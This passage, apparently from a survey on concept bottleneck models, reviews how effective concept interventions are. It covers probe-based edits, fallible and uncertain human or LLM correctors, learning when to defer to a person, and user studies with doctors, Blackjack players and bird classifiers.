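Checking the probe on held-out data would have exposed the problem in Llama, but not in their other test, a small network trained on an artificial sequence. In that network, the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate on held-out data as the penalised one, yet editing with it had almost no effect. They recommend choosing the penalty by how well edits work rather than how well the probe predicts. Their theory covers probes for continuous quantities, while Laguna and colleagues mostly predict yes/no concepts,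 so the same failure is plausible for yes/no probes but not established.

An edit can also succeed but change something else as well. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested this on BERT, an older language model, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited the model's representation of whether the subject was singular or plural. Separately trained probes then measured how fully the subject's number had changed (completeness) and how little the other noun's number had changed (selectivity). Both scores run from 0 to 1.

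Three of their methods resemble Laguna and colleagues' search, because they use the gradient of a nonlinear probe's loss to push the activations towards the desired answer, while limiting how far each activation can move. In the last layer, the best of these scored 0.89 for completeness but only 0.40 for selectivity, while a linear edit scored 1.00 and 0.72. But in the first nine of the twelve layers, the nonlinear edits balanced completeness and selectivity better.

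Laguna and colleagues found that nonlinear probes made corrections more effective on both the artificial data and AwA2. However, they measured only the effect on the predicted label. An edit that also shifts a correlated concept can improve label predictions on average, as propagation can, but mislead the model in cases where the two concepts don't follow their usual correlation. Canby and colleagues' test would reveal such a shift if the developer trains the checking probes on data in which the two concepts are independent.

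Sometimes a concept can be read from a network but has no useful direction to edit. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both text and images, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, and reports probes that were at least 99.9 percent accurate at every layer of both. Editing a single direction worked as intended in Chameleon-7B, but even removing several directions at once had no selective effect in BAGEL.

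### Activations the network never produces

The search keeps z′ close to z, but that does not guarantee that any real image would produce z′. Laguna and colleagues plotted the activations for the artificial data before and after editing. With λ at 0.2, the edited activations mostly stayed among the originals. At 0.4, many lay outside, and the main experiments use 0.8 by default. The setting that makes corrections effective therefore seems to produce activations unlike those the network normally computes.

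Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain when this matters. An unfamiliar change is harmless to the prediction if the later layers cancel it out. It is more worrying if it switches on a part of the network that normal inputs leave silent. They built a small example in which a hidden unit computes

max(0, z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄).

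This hidden unit outputs zero for every natural input of either class. Adding the average difference between the two classes changes one class B input from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, the other units output zero, and the network predicts class A. The edit produces the expected label, but through a path that the network never uses for real members of class A. In an extended version of the example, the same edit makes the network predict a third class when the context changes.

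Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods all produced activations outside the natural range. They did not test Laguna and colleagues' search, but a developer can check it in a similar way. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides a good example of such a check. Edited activations in the language model Gemma 3 differed from the originals no more than natural ones differ from each other. Equally large edits at a neighbouring position had almost no effect, so disruption alone could not explain the paper's result.

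Fine-tuning should reduce this problem, since it trains the upper layers on edited activations. But it covers only the kind of edit seen in training, which corrects half the concepts to their true values at one setting of λ. A radiologist who corrects a single finding makes a different kind of edit.

### Concepts the network never encoded

If a network's activations contain no information about bone spurs, a probe for them can only fit noise. Laguna and colleagues warn that edits based on such a probe are likely to be spurious and may make predictions worse. In their experiments, probes reached an average concept AUC of 0.99 on AwA2 but only 0.74 on MIMIC-CXR, where the unmodified network did not respond to corrections.

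The network may fail to respond because it does not encode the findings, because it encodes them without using them, or because the edit misses the directions the network uses. Corrections may also fail to help a very accurate network because it already has the right values.

Fine-tuning can hide the difference between these cases. It repeatedly writes true concept values into the activations along the probe's directions and trains the upper layers to predict the label from the result. The upper layers could learn to use these corrections even if they did not use those directions before. The fine-tuned chest x-ray network may therefore respond well to a correction of a finding that it still cannot detect in the x-ray.

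Someone who only wants to enter corrections hardly needs to know how much the fine-tuned network's response depends on what the original network had encoded. It matters a great deal, though, if the response is taken as evidence of how the original network reached its answers. Fine-tuning a second copy with random directions in place of the probe's would show the extent of this dependence.

### From single edits to lasting changes

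*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) applies a similar idea to image generators, where the user intervenes to change the picture rather than to make a label more accurate. It adds a module that converts the generator's internal representation into concepts and back. The method changes a concept by swapping the existing logits among its possible values, so they stay in a normal range and nobody has to decide how far to move them. During training, the module also converts the edited representation back into concepts, and training penalizes it if the intended change is missing.

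Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, criticise Laguna and colleagues' edits for affecting only one image at a time. They fit a simple concept-based model to imitate the network on classes that it often confuses, such as two kinds of flower. They then automatically remove the concepts that contribute most to the mistakes and train the network to match the corrected model's predictions on those classes. No person corrects anything while the network is in use, so this method is closer to retraining than to test-time intervention.

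Accuracy rose by up to 2.64 percentage points, from 80.92 to 83.56 percent for one network on CIFAR-10, but most gains were around one point or less. Xiong and colleagues also tried removing random concepts. In six comparisons, with two networks on flowers, birds and aircraft, removing the concepts they had chosen raised accuracy by 0.72 points on average, and removing random ones raised it by 0.30. A substantial part of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra round of training rather than from correcting the right concepts.

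## Correctors who are wrong or unsure

Most experiments on correcting concepts use an oracle, which differs from a radiologist in four ways:

- An oracle makes no errors.
- It has no doubts, so it always enters "present" or "absent" and never "probably present".
- It doesn't get tired, so its hundredth answer is as accurate as its first.
- It always agrees with the people who annotated the data, because its answers are their annotations.

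The last assumption can fail even when the corrector is careful. A radiologist may call a joint space narrow at a different width than the annotators did, but the label predictor has learned from the annotators' threshold. Annotators also make mistakes. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even moderate noise in the training annotations worsens both predictions and interventions.

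### When one correction helps on average

Let m be the model's error rate on a yes/no concept and h the corrector's. If the corrector answers for every image, the concept's error rate changes from m to h, so accuracy improves whenever h is below m.

The effect on the label also depends on how much each change matters. Suppose her errors are independent of the model's. She then fixes a wrong value in a share m(1 − h) of the images and spoils a right one in a share h(1 − m). Her corrections lower the average task loss if

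m(1 − h) · gain > h(1 − m) · damage,

where "gain" is the average fall in loss from a fixed value and "damage" is the average rise from a spoiled one. If the two are equal and positive, the condition reduces to h < m.

Take 1,000 x-rays on which the model is wrong about the bone spur 100 times.

| Radiologist's error rate | Values she fixes | Values she spoils | Wrong values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
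| 5% | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 15% | 85 | 135 | 150 |

If spoiling a correct value does twice as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, even the radiologist with a 5 percent error rate barely helps, because the 45 values she spoils count as 90 against the 95 she fixes. A radiologist whose error rate rises from 5 to 15 percent over a long shift improves the concept's values at first but is making them worse by the end.

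Errors she shares with the model do less harm. If all 50 of her mistakes fall on x-rays that the model also gets wrong, she fixes 50 values and again leaves 50 wrong, but she causes no new errors.

It also helps to ask the radiologist only about the x-rays the model is least certain about. Suppose 80 of the model's 100 errors are among the 200 least certain x-rays. If she has a 15 percent error rate and checks only those, there will be 30 errors among them and 20 elsewhere, or 50 in total instead of 150. This assumes she is no worse on those x-rays than on the others, which is doubtful if the images are unclear.

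On CUB, the condition suggests that ordinary people would do harm. The CBMs of Koh and colleagues get about 3 percent of the voted attribute values wrong, while the annotators get about 18 percent wrong. If annotators answered for every attribute, the error rate measured against the voted values would therefore rise about sixfold.

These calculations assume that the model passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor. In a soft CBM, an answer that agrees with the model still changes the concept's value, for example from 0.6 to 1. If the corrector and the model are both wrong, this moves the value further from the truth.

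### Two correctors with the same average accuracy

A corrector's error rate can also vary between concepts. On their robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues compared two correctors that were each right about 80 percent of the time. One was a simulated expert, equally accurate on every concept. The other was a large language model (LLM), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answered questions about a sharper picture of the robot than the CBM received. The expert recovered 42 percent of the gain from perfect corrections, while the LLM recovered only 11 percent.

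The LLM did so badly because it was right about the robots' knees only half the time, no better than guessing. The CBM did no better on knees, the concept that most often needs correcting, so m and h are both 0.5 and corrections bring no improvement. The expert's error rate on knees was 0.2.

To confirm this explanation, Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two correctors' answers about knees and changed nothing else. The table shows the CBM's accuracy with the right concepts, starting from 84.5 percent without corrections.

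| Corrector | At most 1 | At most 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Expert | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| LLM | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| LLM with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| Expert with the LLM's answers on knees | 84.0 | 83.6 | 84.0 |

Exchanging the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

The expert also helped less as the number of corrections grew. A single correction often goes to the knees, where the model's predictions are little more than guesses. Further corrections go to concepts that the model probably predicts with more than 80 percent accuracy, so the expert introduces more errors than she fixes.

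Other model designs gained even less from the same expert. On average across the three amounts of correction, her corrections raised the CEM's accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered ProbCBM's by 2.6 points and ECBM's by 3.5 points.

A newer LLM might recognise the knees, but any corrector, including a person, can have a similar weak spot. A developer should therefore measure a corrector's accuracy separately for each concept and focus mainly on the concepts the model gets wrong most often.

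### LLMs as correctors of text models

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, used ChatGPT both to label concepts for training and to correct predicted concepts at test time. Their models predict the rating of a restaurant or film review from concepts such as food, service and acting, each of which is positive, negative or unknown. ChatGPT's agreement with the human labels ranged from 60.5 percent for a film's emotional effect to 78.7 percent for a restaurant's service.

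One review praises a bakery's bread and its clean, spacious shop, but warns of a huge line at lunchtime on weekends. The review's rating is four out of five. The model marked both the waiting time and the waiting area as unknown and predicted five. ChatGPT changed the waiting time to negative and the waiting area to positive, and the prediction changed to four. A person then set the waiting area back to unknown, since the review doesn't mention one, and the prediction stayed at four.

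ChatGPT had therefore fixed one value and spoiled another. Someone who checked only the final rating would have missed the mistake.

In a larger test on restaurant reviews, oracle corrections raised accuracy substantially and random wrong ones lowered it, though two wrong corrections lowered it only slightly. The "true" values in this test came partly from ChatGPT, so the gain partly measures agreement with ChatGPT rather than with human readers.

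Tan and colleagues reduced the damage from wrong corrections with a training method called concept-level MixUp. It blends the internal representations, concept labels and ratings of two reviews in the same proportions, such as 80 to 20. The label predictor learns from graded concept values as well as definite ones, which may be why wrong corrections affect it less.

### Corrections with a degree of confidence

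A person who is unsure could enter a probability instead of marking a concept "present" or "absent". For example, someone who thinks a beak is probably dagger-shaped but possibly pointed could enter 0.7 for dagger-shaped, 0.3 for pointed and 0 for the other shapes. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) tested how models handle such answers.

They began with simulated uncertainty. In one task, a model counts the ones among ten handwritten zeros and ones, with one concept for each digit. A setting δ controls the uncertainty. The concept value is a random number between 1 − δ and 1 for a one, and between 0 and δ for a zero. They also blended each picture with one of the opposite digit, so a value of 0.7 goes with a picture that is 70 percent "one" and 30 percent "zero".

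Models trained on definite values gained much less from uncertain corrections, even when the uncertainty was low. On the digits, part of the drop may occur because the blended pictures are harder to read. But Collins and colleagues found a similar drop on chest x-rays, where they apparently made only the concept values less certain.

Training on uncertain values made the models more robust, especially when the level of uncertainty differed between training and test time. But training with too much uncertainty made corrections less useful.

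#### Turning "probably" into a number

Real annotators rarely give probabilities. In CUB, they marked their answer for each group of attributes as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues tried several numbers for "probably" and found that the choice sometimes changed accuracy dramatically.

The usefulness of corrections also depended on which attributes the doubt covered. Someone who is "probably" right about a beak's shape may be unsure between two shapes but certain that it is none of the others. Corrections were much less useful when the person was treated as unsure about every shape.

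CheXpert labels some chest x-ray findings "uncertain". Entering 0 for them, as if they were absent, worked less well than entering a higher value. Training on the uncertain labels made little difference, perhaps because they were only 5 percent of all annotations.

#### Asking people for probabilities

Collins and colleagues built an interface called UElic to avoid guessing what annotators meant. It shows a picture and the possible answers. People select the plausible answers and drag a bar to set the probability of each. The researchers recruited 89 people online, and each described all 28 attribute groups for two bird photographs. The dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 answers.

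Most people were reasonably well calibrated, so features they called 70 percent likely, for example, were present about 70 percent of the time. However, many easy cases of giving rare colours such as purple a probability of 0 improved this result, and a few people were very poorly calibrated. On average, people's probabilities were too low for unlikely features and too high for likely ones. They often chose 0, 100 or the interface's default of 50.

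Some of these apparent errors may be accurate descriptions. Collins and colleagues compared the answers with averages for the whole species, so someone who correctly described an unusual bird would look badly calibrated.

CEMs handled these answers poorly. Some corrections changed a correct species prediction to a wrong one, even when the "skyline" policy chose the questions using the true species and the person's answers. Training on CUB's "probably" ratings reduced the problem but did not remove it. About half of the photographs were ones the models had usually misclassified, so the test was harder than normal use.

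A corrector's probability still replaces the model's estimate, which is part of the difficulty. If someone can't see a bird's belly and enters 0.5 for "black belly", that overwrites the model's prediction, even if a prediction of 0.9 was well supported. Under Bayes' rule, the prediction would stay the same because the answer adds no information.

### Learning when to ask

A developer can train the model to defer to a person only when the person is more likely to be right, instead of replacing the model's prediction whenever a person answers. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) does this with learning to defer. For each concept, and for the label, the model can either output a prediction or select an extra option that defers to the person. When it defers on the label, the person makes the whole decision.

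A wrong answer costs 1, whether it comes from the model or the person, and every question costs an additional λ. The training objective is the sum of these costs over all concepts and the label. For a given input, asking is the better choice when

λ + P(person wrong | input) < P(model wrong | input).

This compares error rates for each input separately and adds a penalty, λ, for using the person's time. If the model has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about a spur and the radiologist has a 10 percent chance, consulting the radiologist reduces the chance of error by 0.2, which is worthwhile at λ = 0.1 but not at λ = 0.25.

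These costs are discrete, so Pugnana and colleagues replace them with a smooth loss for training. In its simplest version, q is the probability that the model assigns to each option, k is the true value, and the loss for one concept is

−log q(k) − (1 − λ) · log q(ask) if the person was right,

−log q(k) − λ · Σⱼ log q(j) if the person was wrong,

where j runs over the possible answers other than "ask". The first term rewards the true answer. The second rewards asking when the person was right, and answering without help when the person was wrong. Training therefore needs the person's own answers as well as the true values.

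Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising such a loss also minimises the original costs if the predictors for different concepts and the label share no trainable parameters. They therefore freeze the image encoder and train a separate small network for each concept and for the label.

#### How often the model asks

The table shows results on artificial data with a person who is always right. All figures except λ are percentages.

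| λ | Task accuracy | Labels the model decides | Concepts the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.05 | 99.8 | 30.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.10 | 98.0 | 65.2 | 24.1 |
| 0.15 | 95.0 | 83.3 | 35.9 |
| 0.20 | 88.6 | 94.7 | 48.2 |
| 0.50 | 83.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The accuracy includes the labels the person supplied, so the highest figures partly measure the person's accuracy. At λ = 0.15, the person still answers 64 percent of the concept questions. A version that could ask only about concepts reached about 91 percent accuracy when the person answered every concept question.

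Asking about the label helps most when the concept list is incomplete. For a set of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers used 16 concepts that could not distinguish deer from cats. With λ at zero, the full model reached 98.4 percent accuracy and predicted 81.6 percent of the labels itself. A version that could ask only about the label reached 91.9 percent accuracy, and one that could ask only about concepts reached 90.7 percent.

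On CUB, the researchers used the annotators' confidence ratings to simulate fallible answers about concepts, but assumed that people always knew the species. The option to ask about concepts brought no clear benefit. One would expect this when the corrector is often less accurate than the model, but the set-up also reverses the usual assumption that people find concepts easier to judge than labels.

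Asking about concepts can still improve predictions for individual birds. For one photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model selected five of the 112 concepts to ask about. Some of the simulated answers were wrong, but together they corrected the predicted species.

#### When the expert changes

The model learns when to ask from one person's answers, so its choices may not suit other people. Suppose the model is wrong about a certain kind of x-ray 20 percent of the time, and the radiologist in the training data is wrong 5 percent of the time. With λ at 0.05, the model learns to ask. If a new colleague is wrong about these x-rays 25 percent of the time, the model still asks, although its own answers would be better. The same can happen when the original radiologist is tired.

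Pugnana and colleagues also simulated people who were right 60 or 80 percent of the time, but they trained a new model for each level of accuracy. These experiments show that the method can adapt to a person during training, but they don't test whether it still works if someone with a different accuracy replaces that person afterwards. *DeCoDe* (2025) makes a similar criticism of fixed rules for deferring to people, noting that human accuracy varies with expertise and familiarity with the task.

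A hospital could reduce the risk by regularly comparing each radiologist's answers with values that later examinations confirm, and retraining the model when the error rates change. But it would need enough confirmed cases for each concept, and the findings that radiologists are most often asked about may also be the hardest to confirm.

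## How people use the ability to correct a model

In the experiments so far, a correction ends when the model recomputes the label. A real radiologist also decides whether to correct anything, and she can still reject the new grade. Experiments with people therefore have three outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- the model's accuracy after correction, which is what an intervention curve shows
- the team's accuracy, meaning how often the person's own final answer is right
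- the person's trust in the model, which researchers measure with questionnaires or by counting how often the person agrees with it

Suppose a model grades a knee wrongly because it predicts a bone spur that isn't there. If a radiologist corrects that prediction and the model then gives the right grade, but she keeps her own wrong grade, the model's accuracy improves and the team's doesn't. If she notices the false spur and gives the right grade without correcting the model, the team's accuracy improves even though the model's grade is still wrong. If being able to edit the model makes her trust it more, she may also accept more of its wrong grades.

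### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) measured all three outcomes in two studies. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 concepts and diagnosed 70 percent of these images correctly. Participants could move a slider for each concept between 0 and 1 and watch the model update its diagnosis. One of the two groups of participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction.

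In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack. They played the first game alone, and a model suggested moves in the other 14. A move counted as right if it matched a published strategy, even if the player lost. Half of the players had a model that was right 98.9 percent of the time. The other half had a model that was right 81.3 percent of the time because it was trained on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Within each half, one group saw only the suggested move, one also saw the concepts, one also had sliders, and one had sliders and saliency maps.

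Many people never used the sliders. Seven of the 12 doctors used them, as did 23 of the 52 Blackjack players who had them. The players changed concepts on only about 60 moves in 728 games.

People also used the sliders to explore. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as an error correction if the person moved a concept only once, to within 0.1 of either end of the slider. By this measure, 13 percent of the edits to the accurate Blackjack model were corrections, compared with 45 percent for the inaccurate one. Players made fewer edits over time when the concepts were right, but kept making about two per move when some were wrong.

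These edits usually made the concepts more accurate, except in the accurate Blackjack model, where there was almost nothing to fix. Task accuracy improved only for the inaccurate Blackjack model and otherwise stayed the same or fell. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts.

Other explanations are possible. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. The skin images came from SkinCon, where Shin and colleagues had found that even true corrections could raise the error. And someone who moves a slider to see what happens may enter a value they know is false.

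People can improve a model's output when they are the authority on the concepts. Furby and colleagues cite a recommender system whose recommendations became 20 to 47 percent more accurate when users edited a list of concepts describing their interests. These edits are more reliable than a doctor's corrections about a skin lesion, because people are rarely wrong about their own interests.

The table shows the team's accuracy in Blackjack, in percent, for the groups without saliency maps.

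| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Sliders too, but did not use them | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Sliders too, and used them | 83.8 | 84.3 |

Seeing the concepts helped (p = 0.042, where p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large). Using the sliders had no clear effect. Players who used them did better with the inaccurate model, but across all the groups with sliders the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.195). Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who did not.

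Furby and colleagues measured trust by counting how often people agreed with the model. Blackjack players agreed with it on 87 percent of the moves where they edited concepts and 77 percent of the others. But an answer counted as agreement if it matched any suggestion the model made for that move, before or after editing, so players had another chance to agree each time the suggestion changed. If only the original suggestions are counted, agreement on the edited moves was also 77 percent, and six moves account for the rise to 87 percent. A player could also raise this measure of trust by adjusting the sliders until the model suggested the move she already wanted.

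When the doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with 82 percent of the model's diagnoses. When they edited the concepts, they agreed with only 66 percent of its original diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suggest that editing keeps doctors' trust in line with the model's 70 percent accuracy. It seems just as likely that the doctors edited the concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

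Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticise the design of these studies. Each Blackjack group had only 13 people, and Blackjack isn't a typical use of a CBM. The sliders could also confuse people, since it is unclear what a halfway value means for a yes/no concept such as "the dealer's cards are worth ten".

They also object that the studies lacked control groups. No Blackjack group played every game without the model, so comparing later games with the first would not separate the model's help from the effect of practice. The skin study had no groups that worked alone, saw only the model's diagnosis, or saw the concepts without sliders. The doctors averaged 78 percent accuracy, compared with the model's 70 percent, but they might have done as well without the model.

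### Fraudulent emails and two sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two larger studies with these control groups. In the final samples, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person saw ten items and received no feedback. The researchers chose items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two, which meant that anyone who always copied it would score 80 percent.

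The two tasks differ in how familiar they are and how clear their concepts are. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but they may disagree about concepts such as "time pressure" or "operational tone". Few can tell the two sparrows apart, but most can see a striped chest or a white throat. Each model used six concepts, three supporting each answer, and the researchers chose photographs that showed all the relevant body parts.

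One group had no support, a second saw only the model's label, and a third also saw which concepts the model had detected. A fourth group could click on a concept to switch it on or off, and the model then updated its label. The table shows the percentage of people's own answers that were right.

| Task | No support | Label only | Label and concepts | Concepts people can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
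| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

With emails, people were more accurate with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but seeing concepts did not make them significantly more accurate than seeing the label alone. Concepts did help on the emails that the model got wrong, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the label.

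With sparrows, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, but the label alone was not. In direct comparisons, neither version with concepts differed significantly from the label alone, so the results don't show that concepts are better.

The gain on sparrows came from the birds the model got right. Unaided people were right on 74 percent of these, compared with 85 to 90 percent for the three groups with support. On the birds the model got wrong, people who could change the concepts were right 60 percent of the time, while the published averages imply about 70 percent for unaided people. The model's wrong answers may have misled some users, but this difference was not significant.

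### Which concepts people changed

People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. In the sparrow task, they changed 33 percent of the wrong concepts and 5 percent of the right ones. In the email task, they changed 22 percent of the wrong ones and 9 percent of the right ones. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did, 30 of 86 with sparrows and 31 of 87 with emails. Those who did therefore changed about half of the wrong sparrow concepts.

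Whether users' changes improve the list depends on how many concepts are wrong to begin with. Sparrow users fix 33 percent of the wrong concepts and spoil 5 percent of the right ones, so their changes improve the list only if more than 13 percent of the concepts are wrong. For emails, the threshold is 29 percent. If one concept in six is wrong, sparrow users fix more values than they spoil, while email users spoil more than they fix.

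This may be why changes to concepts were associated with more accurate answers only for sparrows. People were right about 88 percent of the birds whose concepts they changed and 79 percent of the others. For emails, the figures were 82 and 83 percent.

The calculation treats every change as a correction, but the instructions also invited people to explore. It also depends on who decides which values are wrong. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts separately and agreed on 90 percent of them for the birds but only 74 percent for the emails. Some of the values that email users supposedly changed from right to wrong may have been open to interpretation.

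### The controls or the people who used them

Bogani and colleagues found that accuracy in the group that could change sparrow concepts rose from 83 to 86 percent when they left out the people who never changed one. The 86 percent was significantly higher than the 79 percent for people who saw only the label, but only barely (p = 0.049).

This comparison removes the less active people from only one of the two groups. The people who used the controls may have been more motivated, and might also have done better with just the label. Bogani and colleagues accept that this self-selection may explain part of the difference, but say it probably doesn't explain all of it, because leaving out the inactive people did not bring a comparable improvement for emails.

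The reply is only partly convincing. Extra effort may help less with emails, and leaving out the inactive people did improve the email result somewhat. In the researchers' statistical model, it raised the odds of a right answer, relative to those of unaided people, from 1.65 to 2.04 times for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for sparrows.

A comparison among only the people who used the controls gives better support. Their odds of a right answer were 2.9 times as high on the birds whose concepts they changed as on the others. The analysis adjusts for differences between people and between photographs, so the result can't just reflect some people trying harder. But the same person may still look more carefully at some birds, and for that reason both change the concepts and answer correctly.

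The most direct test of the controls compares people who could change the concepts with people who could only see them. With sparrows, the first group scored 83 percent and the second scored 82 percent. Active users scored 86 percent, which was not significantly better than 82 percent (p = 0.71). The study therefore gives some evidence that concepts help people who engage with them, but little evidence that being able to change the concepts adds much.

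A stronger test would require a randomly selected group to review every concept before answering, then compare everyone in that group with everyone who sees fixed concepts. This would avoid excluding people for being inactive.

The sparrow study excluded 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 of them in the group without support and only nine in the group that could change concepts. Those who remained in the group without support may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's support look less useful than it is.

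Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and actively use the controls. This is plausible, but the study can't show which of the first two conditions matters more, because the sparrow task met both and the email task met neither.

### Confidence and trust

Being able to change the concepts made people more confident about sparrows than having no support. Their median confidence was 4 rather than 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. They were also more accurate, so the extra confidence may have been justified. For emails, confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

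An eight-question survey found no significant difference in overall trust between the groups with support. In both studies, though, people who used the controls agreed less than people who saw only the label with one statement, that the system could do the task better than a novice. The median ratings on the seven-point scale were 3.5 versus 4 for emails and 4 versus 5 for sparrows.

Bogani and colleagues suggest that interacting with the concepts may have reduced trust in the model's abilities. The lower rating of the model was less accurate, because the model was right on 80 percent of the items, while unaided people were right on 73 to 76 percent.

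Visible mistakes in the concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. For sparrows that the model had classified correctly, Bogani and colleagues estimated that each wrong concept lowered people's odds of answering correctly by 28 percent if they could not change the concepts, but did not lower them if they could. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant, and neither trend was significant on its own.

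*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measures trust differently, using clinicians' ratings of individual predictions. Trust was 17.5 percent higher with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. It averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. It barely varied with the AI's confidence, averaging 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Higher trust is therefore weak evidence that people can tell when to rely on a model.

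### How many concepts a person can check

People may leave errors uncorrected because there are too many concepts to check. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this with 125 online workers. Some of them marked which concepts on a list were present in photographs of places, and the length of the list differed between groups.

| Concepts on the list | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph |
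|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s |

At the pace of the last group, checking all 112 bird attributes in CUB would take almost three minutes per photograph.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people to choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, after showing them how often each correctly explained the model's predictions. Most preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32, which reflects these preferences rather than a sharp fall in performance, since recognition dropped most between 8 and 16 concepts.

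Reviewing a model's predictions could be easier than marking every concept from scratch, or it could make people more likely to accept mistakes. A selection policy could direct their attention to a few concepts, but a short list isn't enough by itself to ensure that people correct the mistakes. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to keep the task manageable, and people still left two thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts unchanged.

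### Letting users choose the concepts

Another option is to let users decide which concepts the model uses. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, built a model that can predict the label from any subset of its concepts without retraining. Its label predictor receives the chosen concept values, with zeros in place of the others, followed by a list that records which concepts are in use. If a user switches off the second of three concepts, the input is

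(c₁, 0, c₃, 1, 0, 1).

The last three numbers let the label predictor distinguish an unused concept from an absent one. Training on random subsets of different sizes helps it learn to work with whatever the user selects.

The model can also suggest a subset of concepts for each image. It starts with every concept and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the label prediction most certain. On CUB, using six of the 28 attribute groups gave 76.1 percent accuracy, compared with 75.3 percent for all 28.

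Corrections also raise accuracy faster when the model uses a smaller set of concepts. When an oracle corrected randomly chosen concepts, models with small sets overtook those with the full list after a few corrections. This is probably partly because small sets leave out concepts that matter little, so fewer corrections are wasted on them. A good policy for choosing which concepts to correct might achieve some of the same benefit with the full list.

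Barker and colleagues showed 30 people 30 bird photographs each and asked which of the 28 attribute groups were relevant for identifying the species. The model was less accurate with the groups people chose than with random sets of the same size. Their choices for the same photograph differed by 9.6 groups on average. People often picked general features such as shape and bill length but rarely nape colour, and some said certain concepts were hard to understand.

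The participants were not necessarily bird experts, and specialists might choose better. Participants also weren't asked which concepts they could check reliably. Someone who can judge a bird's shape but not its nape may still make more useful corrections if the model's concepts include shape. Users could start from a set of concepts generated by the model and remove those they can't judge, but Barker and colleagues expect such changes to lower the model's accuracy before correction.

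Users might also want to exclude a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex. Switching off that concept removes its direct effect on the prediction, but related concepts that remain in use can still carry information about it.

### Evidence from clinics

Medical papers still often simulate the clinician's corrections. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* replaces every predicted skin concept with its true value and reports better diagnoses on all its datasets. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaces only the wrongly predicted concepts in models for breast and lung images. This raised the AUC by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules.

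The second simulation assumes that the person correcting the model already knows which predicted concepts are wrong. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* acknowledges this and calls for tests in which radiologists choose what to review and correct.

Some work involves doctors more directly. *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias* (2024) presents a model that diagnoses tumours at the back of the eye and accepts feedback from experts. It reports that the model's concepts agree well with senior doctors' judgments and help junior doctors make accurate diagnoses. Benefiting from seeing the concepts is different from benefiting from correcting them, as the sparrow study illustrates.

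*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* uses a design that could help separate these effects. Clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and also saw an explanation in the third. Researchers could add a fourth stage in which clinicians can correct the model's concepts, but would need to vary the order of the stages between clinicians, since people may also improve with practice.
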